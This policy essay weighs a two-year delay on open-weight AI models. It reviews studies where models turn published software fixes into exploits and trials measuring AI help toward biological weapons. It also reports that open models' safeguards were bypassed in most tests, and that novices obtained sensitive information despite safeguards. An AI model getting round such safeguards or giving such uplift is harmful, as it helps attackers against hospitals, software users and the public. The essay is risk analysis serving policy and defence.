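Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that restrictions on either kind of model make people less safe. Defenders greatly outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. They control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before release. Saxe also thinks defenders have more to gain, because skilled attackers can already break into any organisation they choose, while defenders are losing and so have a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly.

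Saxe would therefore make the best closed models widely available, with monitoring to catch misuse. This is compatible with a two-year delay for open weights, and even supports the delay by giving defenders the stronger models. Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, mainly because the rest of the world may otherwise come to run its computer systems on Chinese models. Saxe considers this more dangerous than the help that criminals would get from stronger open-weight models.

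Henry Papadatos, of the safety nonprofit SaferAI, thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't change its defences that quickly. He was responding to Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, who had said a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos called this overstated and thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

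A large company's computing power helps a hospital only if the company makes the software the hospital uses, so numbers alone are not enough to settle the dispute. Murphy and Stone similarly argue that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result benefits only organisations that invest in defence. In the model, if defenders fix nothing, the number of open flaws rises with the attackers' skill and never falls.

Saxe's claim about motivation is also doubtful. The essay lists basic weaknesses that let attackers into most networks, such as old software with known flaws and accounts protected only by a password. Organisations have had good reasons to fix these for years and many still haven't, so better AI alone is unlikely to change that.

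But Saxe is probably right about the companies that write widely used software, and their work protects many customers who only install updates. Aspen Digital, a policy group that has tried to measure the balance across the whole internet, also finds signs that defenders are gaining, especially in software security. Papadatos's objection is stronger for organisations that run old or unusual systems, where nobody is searching for flaws on their behalf.

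### What criminals have done with open models

Criminals are interested in open-weight models. Axios reported in June 2026 that users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's safeguards. Some criminals who had been buying specially made malicious models or stolen access to closed ones could now run GLM-5.2 themselves instead. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the test.

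AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Fasano and colleagues think GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question because it sells competing models.

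The known attacks are less dramatic. Jason Baker, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint, told Axios that much of the AI-made malware researchers had seen was not very good, and that most criminals still lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. Saxe cites reports from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that AI had mostly improved existing methods, such as researching targets and deceiving people. Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic.

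Except for VulnCheck's, these judgements predate GLM-5.3, so they are weak evidence of what criminals can do with the latest open-weight models. VulnCheck's count is only indirect evidence, because it covers flaws that Anthropic found, and criminals with their own models may be exploiting other flaws.

Investigators may not recognise that an attack used an open-weight model, because no developer has a record of it. When Hugging Face published its account of the July break-in, it had reconstructed the attacker's actions in detail but still could not tell whether the model used was open or closed.

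## How long do software fixes take to reach those who need them?

Organisations typically take about six weeks to finish installing the fix for a flaw that attackers are already using, according to the Verizon data in CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Some machines never get the fix. AI models can turn a published fix into a working attack within days or even hours. Finding flaws during a preparation window therefore protects people only once the fixes are installed on their machines.

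### From discovery to installation

According to Murphy and Stone, when someone privately reports a flaw, the software's maker usually confirms it, writes a fix and tests that the fix doesn't break anything else. The maker then publishes the fix, with a short description in a public catalogue. Every organisation that uses the software then has to work out whether it runs an affected version, test the update on its own systems and install it without interrupting its work.

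Software makers with paid staff often fix flaws quickly. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, reports that makers fixed 96.9% of these flaws within its 90-day deadline or an extension. Installing the fixes takes longer, especially when the flawed software is part of another product. Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014, was in OpenSSL, a free software library that protects internet connections. The fix was simple, and people who ran web servers could install it quickly. But owners of industrial control systems that contained OpenSSL had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test the device's software, and they never got the update if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

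An organisation can also overlook a system that needs the fix. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in a tool it used to build web applications, and its staff spent a few days installing the fix. They missed one old application because the company relied on employees to remember what software each system ran. Attackers got in through it in May and took the records of about 148 million Americans over the 76 days before Equifax noticed.

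### How a fix reveals the flaw

An attacker can compare a program before and after an update to see what changed. If the update adds a check on the length of some text, for instance, the old version probably mishandles text that is too long. The attacker can then build an attack for machines that still run the old version.

Turning a published fix into an attack used to be slow work for specialists. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 began 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 published flaws. An organisation that updated monthly was therefore usually safe from such attacks.

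Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested whether AI removes that margin. They tested Claude models on 18 recent fixes for the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages. Each model was given the changed code and working copies of the program from before and after the fix, but no internet access. Claude Mythos Preview crashed the old version using 14 of the 18 flaws and built working attacks for eight, the first in just under an hour. If it had started when Mozilla published the fix for that first flaw, the attack would have been ready about 18 days before the repaired browser shipped.

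The Windows test was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code, so the models had to work from the finished program. Mythos Preview built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes, for about $2,000 each on average. All eight would have been ready before the update reached any computer in Windows Autopatch, a service that installs Microsoft's updates automatically. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those. Organisations that use such ratings to decide which fixes can wait may be delaying urgent ones.

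These tests covered only part of a real attack. The Firefox attacks worked against one component running outside the full browser, and the Windows flaws help only someone who can already run programs on the computer. Anthropic had also switched off its safeguards, which would hinder an ordinary customer trying to do the same.

An open-weight model has since attacked the full browser. Mozilla publishes Firefox fixes in its source code before it ships them. It labels them as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention, according to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026). *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI told GLM-5.3 to look for such fixes, gave it some simple tools and left it to work alone for up to 48 hours. For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26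 October, GLM-5.3 built a web page that could steal a file from anyone who opened it, and the computing cost about $1,000.

Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including setting up the tests. It spent about as much on similar attacks against Chrome, and they failed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch reported it. This is worrying because Mozilla had by then spent months using stronger models to fix hundreds of flaws, and an attack with an open-weight model still succeeded.

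GLM-5.3's safeguards did not interfere with Epoch's work. Axios reported that Z.ai had held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, but Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests.

### How quickly organisations install fixes

Verizon's figures cover more than 13,000 organisations in the year to October 2025. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in a catalogue kept by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, down from 38% a year earlier. The catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used and that organisations have most reason to fix. The median time to fully fix them rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of the breaches whose starting point Verizon knew, up from 20%.

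AI probably didn't cause this decline. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. That surge has since added to organisations' work.

Verizon drew partly on data from the security company Qualys, whose more than a billion records count each flaw on each machine as a separate case. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of these cases were still unfixed 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. About 9%, or 47 million cases, had no prospect of being fixed soon. Abbasi concludes that patching by human staff has reached its limit and that organisations need automated repair, which Qualys sells.

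The same records can be read more hopefully, because the share of cases still open after 28 days fell from about 45% to 35% in four years, even as the number of cases grew from 69 million to 527 million. Organisations now close far more cases within 28 days, but the number still open after that has also grown.

Even installing fixes immediately would not stop every attack. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a count of 884 flaws that attackers were first seen using in 2025. For 29% of them, attacks had begun on or before the day the flaw entered the public catalogue.

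### What a longer window changes

A four-month preparation window is longer than the 43-day median, but defenders publish fixes throughout the window, so an organisation would still lack the latest ones when it ends. The table shows how many fixes a machine would lack on the day attackers can download a model that exploits the flaws they fix, assuming defenders publish ten fixes a month for a program.

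| Time the owner takes to install a fix | Missing after a four-month window | Missing after a two-year window |
|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 14 of 40 | 14 of 240 |
| One year | 40 of 40 | 120 of 240 |
| Never installs | 40 of 40 | 240 of 240 |

The number of fixes a machine is missing depends on how quickly its owner installs them, so a longer window does not by itself reduce that number. If nobody updates the machine, a longer window leaves it worse off in one respect, because attackers can learn from 240 published fixes instead of 40.

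The extra 20 months can still help, because attackers spend that time without the model and defenders may start to run out of flaws to find. If defenders found only two a month in the second year, the machine with a one-year delay would lack 24 fixes at the end of that year instead of 120, and the one with a 43-day delay would lack about three.

A two-year delay would also have kept attacks like Epoch's out of reach of open-weight models for now. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, built no working attacks in Anthropic's Firefox test, and the rule would currently allow only models about a year older. Less well-protected software is easier to attack, though. Murphy and Stone report that one of them exploited several serious flaws within hours while building a security benchmark, with help only from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the flaws' public descriptions and the record of changes to the code. That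 model dates from 2024, so a two-year rule would already permit an open-weight equivalent. But the user was an expert, and a novice might have got much less from it.

### Old systems and few staff

Only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, according to a 2025 government survey that Murphy and Stone cite. At organisations that lag in security, a year without an attack gives managers little reason to spend more on it. Much of the cost of a breach also falls on people outside the organisation. The WannaCry ransomware attack caused over $4 billion in losses and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, although its victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom.

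These organisations may not improve quickly even when they know what is wrong. Equifax had a security department, and an audit years before the breach had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of its systems. The company worked on modernising its security for two years before the attack and still missed several of its main goals. This is only one case, but Equifax had far more money than a rural hospital. If many organisations wait until they are attacked to improve their security, they will also compete for the same scarce specialists.

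Some equipment is slow to update even with a competent owner. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances, whose owners may be able to stop them only at fixed times or may depend on the manufacturer for every update. The software engineer who blogs as jyn adds that some critical systems need a technician to visit in person. A fix for Linux also does not protect a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012.

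### The shortage of people to make repairs

Pesoli and colleagues locate the main bottleneck earlier, among the maintainers who have to check and repair code as AI makes suspected flaws cheap to find. In their model, the cost of each accepted repair is

(*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) / (*N* × π).

Here *G* is the cost of generating reports, *V* of checking them, *R* of preparing fixes and tests, and *T* of reviewing and releasing the result. *N* is the number of reports and π is the share that describe real vulnerabilities.

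Anthropic's first search of Firefox produced 112 reports, of which about a fifth (22) were accepted as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert takes between half an hour and two hours to check each report and costs $100–250 an hour. Checking all 112 would then cost $5,600–56,000, or roughly $250–2,500 per accepted vulnerability, excluding the cost of the AI search. They offer this as an illustration, since nobody has published the actual hours.

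More accurate models, such as the one used in Project Glasswing, should reduce the work of checking. But they also find more real flaws for maintainers to repair, which raises the total for *R* and *T*. This helps explain why Glasswing found flaws so much faster than maintainers fixed them.

Pesoli and colleagues want companies that depend on free software to pay for the search for flaws, check the results and draft the repairs before they contact a maintainer. The researchers would judge such programmes by accepted fixes per hour of a maintainer's time. This approach seems right for volunteer projects, but it would do less for an organisation like Equifax, which already had the fix and failed to install it everywhere.

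### Ways to speed up repairs, and what they cost

Automatic updates are the most proven remedy. Firefox downloads its own fixes, and the user only has to restart it. Mozilla now releases small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, and Chrome also updates weekly. Ament and colleagues think this may still be too slow, since GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. They recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. As the Windows results show, secrecy offers limited protection because a model can study the finished program as soon as users receive it.

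Installing updates quickly also increases the risk of outages, because an update can break the system it is meant to protect, particularly if the organisation runs old software written in-house. Careful organisations therefore test updates first and install them on a few machines at a time. Testing gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw, but an untested update could stop a hospital's computers as effectively as an attack would. jyn would instead disconnect more critical systems from the internet and require someone to be present for each update. This blocks many remote attacks, but it needs staff that small organisations don't have.

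AI can write many of the fixes. According to jyn, models do this well if they follow a structured procedure, review their own work repeatedly and test the result before a person sees it. They could also adapt fixes to older versions of a program, which would help people who can't move to the newest one. But human reviewers still have to understand what each fix changes, and Pesoli and colleagues warn that a hundred fixes at once are much harder to understand than one. For those who install fixes late, AI may be more useful for keeping track of their systems. Murphy and Stone think automatic inventories could have found Equifax's forgotten server, although each company would have to adapt such a tool to its own network.

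The US government is trying to coordinate the work. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed the Treasury to set up a clearing house with AI companies and operators of essential services. The clearing house is meant to prevent duplicate searches for flaws, confirm the flaws that are found, decide which repairs are most urgent and help distribute them. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it began work in July under the name Gold Eagle and that its participants include providers of open-source software.

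A shared list could stop five companies from sending a volunteer the same report. But Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts told Geller (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that the government had oversold the project, though it could help organisations decide what to fix first. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but jyn calls the order unfunded and voluntary, and wants federal money for repairs, along with deadlines and penalties. A small utility without money or staff would gain little from knowing what to fix first, because it couldn't make the repairs.

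A more lasting solution is to have fewer flaws to repair. Many serious ones come from programming languages that let a program read or write the wrong part of a computer's memory. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust, which prevent most of these mistakes, and adding protections that block whole types of attack. But Murphy and Stone found in 2025 that AI was much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. New code can also introduce new flaws. Rewriting a large program would be hard to do in four months, which is one of the better reasons to want a two-year delay.

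### Which systems would two years protect?

Browsers and large cloud services would probably benefit most reliably from a two-year delay, because their makers can install a fix almost everywhere within days or weeks. The delay would let them remove many more flaws and rewrite some of their riskiest code. They would still need to ship each new fix very quickly once attackers had the model.

The difference between four months and two years matters most to organisations that install fixes, but slowly. A factory that stops its machines once a year might have no chance to install fixes in four months, but would have about two in two years. A hospital could use the two years to budget for new equipment and replace its most exposed devices. Both would have to start early, and Equifax's experience suggests that many organisations would not finish in time.

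A two-year delay would not protect equipment whose manufacturer no longer exists, unless the owner replaced it or disconnected it from networks that attackers can reach.

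## Is biology harder to defend than software?

Biology is probably harder to defend than software, because protecting people from a new disease takes factories, clinics and a lot of money. A two-year delay would give governments time to do some of this work, but a better AI model would speed up only parts of it.

The danger also depends on whether AI models help people make biological weapons they couldn't have made otherwise. Strong evidence shows that models answer expert questions well, but the evidence that they help beginners succeed in a laboratory is much weaker.

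### The asymmetry argument

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worried in a statement the company published in July 2026 that capable models could make it quick to weaponise a virus able to cause a pandemic, using widely available materials, while defence would take several years even in the best case. He gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines. He did not treat the question as settled and wanted testers to investigate it before a release.

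The full argument has four premises.

1. Nobody can patch a human body. Ngo made this point in the 2024 thread on open-source AI. Even if the defence of infrastructure keeps up with attackers, human bodies remain a roughly fixed and very vulnerable target.
2. An attacker can make a pathogen faster than defenders can develop, test and deliver a vaccine.
3. One success may be enough, because a contagious disease spreads by itself.
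4. AI models give people help that they need and can't easily get elsewhere.

Immunity is harder to distribute than a software patch, because somebody has to manufacture every dose of a vaccine and give it to a person, who may refuse it. However, people can also be protected without any change to their bodies. Cities ended most cholera by cleaning their drinking water, and a good mask filters out even a virus that nobody has seen before. These measures resemble the filters and barriers that protect computers nobody can update.

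Covid-19 is a fair test of the second premise. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. Britain began vaccinating the public in December, by which time about 1.5 million people had died. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Amodei's estimate of several years is therefore too long for the first doses but about right for protecting the whole world.

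Attackers also need time to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and repeat whatever fails, and an AI model can't make cells grow faster for either attackers or vaccine companies. Defenders are at a disadvantage mainly because they have to protect billions of people, while an attacker has to succeed only once, in one place.

The third premise holds only for some diseases. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five Americans, but the disease did not spread between victims. SARS spread between people in 2003, but public health measures stopped it without a vaccine after about 8,000 cases. Similar measures failed to stop Covid-19.

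Where one success would be enough, the number of people who try matters a lot. As an invented example, suppose ten groups each have a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If a model raises each group's chance to 1.4%, that overall chance rises to 13%. If the model also leads 50 groups to try instead of ten, it rises to 51%. A model that gives each person only modest help could therefore still be dangerous if millions of people can download it.

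Ngo thought people easily become too frightened of terrorists and should worry more about a state such as North Korea gaining the ability to kill billions. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis which found that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that other countries mostly have to deter a state programme.

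### Answering expert questions

Researchers have tested the fourth premise most, and the results depend on what they asked people to do. Models help most with answering questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners who could use several leading models of 2025 with beginners who had only the internet. Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without models. Another 47 had technical training and received programming tasks, usually one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

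Across eight sets of biology problems, beginners with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Beginners with models beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, which means many participants did not get the models' best performance. Almost 90% of participants with models reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

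Other tests of expert knowledge give similar results. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists on practical virology problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 58% on a version of that test, where experts averaged 22%. But these tests use well-posed questions written by experts. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know what to ask and may not recognise a bad answer.

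### Writing a plan

Planning a long project is harder than answering separate questions, because one serious mistake can ruin the whole plan. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude helps people with this kind of planning. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Bengio and colleagues describe Claude's help as substantial, whereas earlier studies had found little or no effect. The Institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

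In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial with a harder task and better-trained participants. It gave biologists with doctorates, but no experience of weapons, 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for recreating a known virus. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Help available | Participants | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
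| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

Six people who had only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Nobody produced a complete plan, and even the best plan had two critical errors. Anthropic had decided beforehand to consider an average below 1.8 notable. The groups were small, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may be why it did better than the group with the newer Opus 4.6.

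By September, Anthropic's judgement of its latest model, Mythos 5.1, was less reassuring. The company treats the model as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon, though it is not certain of this. It does not think the model can replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon. Biology experts who tried to misuse the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. They found that it made large numerical errors and was too optimistic until challenged, so a user who couldn't spot the mistakes would probably carry them into later work.

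In an independent review, MCNAIR objects that Anthropic's conclusion about new weapons relies mostly on the judgement of experts, possibly fewer than ten. This is a fair criticism, because the three experts who assessed the model's help with chemistry disagreed widely. Two compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

### Succeeding in a laboratory

The best evidence about practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had access to the leading models of mid-2025, with some of the safeguards switched off, and the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks modelled the steps needed to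 produce a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, compared with five people without models (6.6%). That difference is too small to mean anything. The model group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. People in that group also tended to get further before stopping, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

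Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered people's chances somewhat or more than doubled them. The range is wide because so few people finished. The trial's designers had expected success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

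Participants who used the models more did not do better, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Do the practical barriers still hold?

Some experts take results like these as evidence that practical skill, equipment and regulated materials still stop most people. The skill is often called tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, improving written advice will not help much.

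*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives another explanation for some of the failures in the same trial. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials on a computer before starting the practical work. In the original analysis, 56 participants with models appeared to choose correctly, but only 12 (21%) completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had used a workable combination of materials and method in their final attempt. Among those 29, the success rate was 41%.

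Many of the other participants had received bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly worded questions much better. They therefore expect a new trial to find a larger effect. The 41% may overstate how well the others could have done with better advice, because those who chose the right materials may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But the figure is good evidence that the trial's overall result is out of date.

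*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that relying on inexperience is a weak security strategy, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. One result from the trial supports this argument, as 55% of the beginners who had only the internet managed to grow cells, a task that is supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

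Materials and equipment are a separate barrier, which the trial barely tested. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and everything in it, and participants did the steps as separate tasks instead of one continuous project. A real attacker would have to set up a laboratory and buy supplies without attracting attention. Amodei's phrase "widely available materials" implies that this is easy or soon will be. Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to judge how much these barriers still hold people back.

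People who already have training and a laboratory face fewer of these barriers. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases. Such research can also have peaceful purposes, so the cases don't prove that anyone was building a weapon. But Anthropic could stop these scientists only because they were using a closed model.

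Current models probably give trained people useful help with known dangers and beginners some help, though how much is very uncertain. No published trial has tested beginners using late-2026 models in a laboratory.

### Hassabis's 18-month warning

In July 2026 Hassabis told Axios that AI's current cyber risks were "warning shots". Axios paraphrased him as saying that within 18 months (by January 2028), open models beyond any government's control could have those cyber capabilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats.

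The date is plausible. If open-weight models trail by four to ten months in biology, roughly as they do in other fields, an open-weight model would match Claude Mythos 5.1 between January and July 2027. A two-year delay would hold back such a model until September 2028. But nobody has published a measurement of the lag in biology, and removing dangerous knowledge from training data might lengthen it.

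Part of the two-year delay may already have passed. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help beginners make weapons. A two-year rule would permit an open-weight equivalent in May 2027, but open-weight models have already passed Opus 4 in general ability, judging by CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro is about level with the later GPT-5. Closed developers still restrict this kind of help. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the public version has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for a version with fewer.

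### Specialised biological models

A delay for general models would not cover specialised biological models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. Scientists use them to predict how a molecule will behave or to design a new one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI tools for biology from 76 countries. Developers released almost as many of these tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

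The same analysis examined 57 of the most advanced tools in detail. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of them (about 13) had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those (about eight) were fully open source. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

General and specialised models help different people. A general model can explain a procedure, suggest why an experiment failed and help organise a project, so it could be useful to a beginner. A specialised model might help an expert design something new, but its user has to know what to ask for, and many of its designs fail when tested. In one experiment, researchers used a specialised model to generate the complete genetic sequence of a working virus that infects bacteria, not people.

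The division between general models and specialised tools is becoming less clear. General models can now operate these tools in response to requests typed in ordinary language, and they are starting to do some of the specialised work themselves. In an exercise on predicting and designing genetic sequences, Claude Mythos Preview ranked above three quarters of 57 skilled human participants, though below the best of them.

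A two-year rule based on the general frontier would therefore miss some specialised models. A university could publish the best protein-design model in the world the day it finished training, if that model were poor at everything else. But restricting such models would also seriously hinder the people who use them to design vaccines and medicines.

### What could defenders build in two years?

Open-weight models currently trail the frontier by four to ten months, and few of the main defences against a new disease could be ready in that time. Two years would be enough for some of them, if governments started immediately.

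Screening DNA orders is probably the quickest defence to put in place. A company that sells synthetic DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Some large suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009, so the software exists and a government could make its use compulsory within two years. Makers of machines that produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory could build in similar checks. Gounder lists gaps in DNA screening among the weaknesses that Anthropic's five cases exposed.

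Better AI could help suppliers recognise a dangerous sequence that doesn't closely match anything on the list, but it could also help a customer disguise one. When Anthropic tested this with ten pathogens, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of them, though the company doubts that the test shows whether the design would work. AI can't make every country adopt the screening rule, and an attacker could order from a supplier in a country that hasn't. Screening also can't stop someone from using dangerous material they already have.

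Waste water can reveal an outbreak before many people have seen a doctor, because infected people shed traces of the virus. Several countries set up sampling networks within about a year during the Covid-19 pandemic, so two years is realistic for a country with laboratories and sewers. Looking for a known virus is fairly simple, but finding an unknown one means reading large amounts of genetic material and noticing that something unfamiliar is becoming more common. AI could make that analysis faster and cheaper. But sampling can't detect an outbreak until some people are infected, and officials then have to act on a warning that may be false.

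Stockpiling protective equipment requires no scientific advance. Good masks work against many airborne diseases, including unknown ones, and they let nurses, power-station staff and delivery drivers keep working before a vaccine exists. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the US national stockpile held only about 1% of the masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. A rich country could probably buy enough for its essential workers in two years. AI might improve the planning, but factories still have to make the masks, and governments have to replace them as they expire. The main obstacle is that governments have to keep spending money on equipment they may never use.

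Cleaner indoor air would take longer. Better ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light reduce the amount of virus people breathe in. Hospitals and schools could install portable filters within months, and a two-year programme could reach many of the most crowded buildings. Refitting most of a country's buildings would probably take decades. AI can help engineers design systems and find the buildings with the worst air, but it can't install the equipment. Newer types of ultraviolet lamp also need long-term safety studies, which can't be sped up.

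AI's help is easiest to overestimate with vaccines. AI could design better ones, perhaps against a whole family of viruses, but Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in days in 2020 and spent most of the next 11 months on testing and manufacturing. Testing is slow because volunteers take weeks to respond to a dose, and researchers have to wait to see whether it protects people and whether it has side effects. International health organisations aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Two years could allow time for a lot of preparation towards that goal, such as running early trials of vaccines against related viruses and building factories that can switch quickly to a new product, but it would not guarantee a vaccine against a disease that nobody has seen.

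The other defences would give a vaccine more time to arrive. Suppose the first doses are ready 100 days after health authorities detect a new disease. The table shows how many infections there would be by then, depending on how early the authorities detect the disease and how quickly it spreads.

| Infections double every | Detected at 100 infections | Detected at 1,600 infections |
|---|---|---|
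| 5 days | 105 million | 1.7 billion |
| 10 days | 102,000 | 1.6 million |
| 20 days | 3,200 | 51,000 |

Real outbreaks don't grow this steadily, because people change their behaviour and those who recover may become immune. But the example shows why masks and clean air could matter more than a slightly faster vaccine. If infections double every ten days instead of every five, there are a thousand times fewer of them. If they still double every five days but the vaccine is ready ten days sooner, there are four times fewer.

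AI can help both attackers and defenders plan. In an exercise for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked five biologists, each working with an AI expert, to devise a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best plan from a non-specialist beat one of the specialists' plans on every measure. This suggests that a country with few experts could use a strong model to prepare better plans, though it would still need the money, laboratories and trained staff to carry them out.

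## Whom does withholding weights delay, and what does it cost?

Withholding a model's weights most delays people who have no other way to get the same capability. These include the amateur criminals that supporters of a delay want to stop, but also the small hospitals and volunteer programmers they want to protect. A spy agency is delayed less because it may be able to steal the weights or use a rival's model.

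*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes this problem mathematically. Its numbers are illustrative, so the results can't settle whether to publish a particular model, but they show which facts the decision depends on. Nobody has measured most of those facts.

### Three groups and four policies

Commey considers three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, have the resources to look for a substitute for a withheld model. Opportunists are attackers with little money or skill, who act mainly when a model is easy to get. Distributed defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who protect software, often with local knowledge that a large security company lacks.

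The developer already has a dual-use model and chooses one of four policies.

| Policy | Who can use the model |
|---|---|
| Controlled access | Only people whom the developer admits to its own service |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders immediately, and everyone after a set time |
| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone immediately, with default safeguards that a skilled user can remove |
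| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone immediately, with few safeguards |

A two-year delay most resembles the defender-first window, except that closed developers usually sell their models to the public during the wait.

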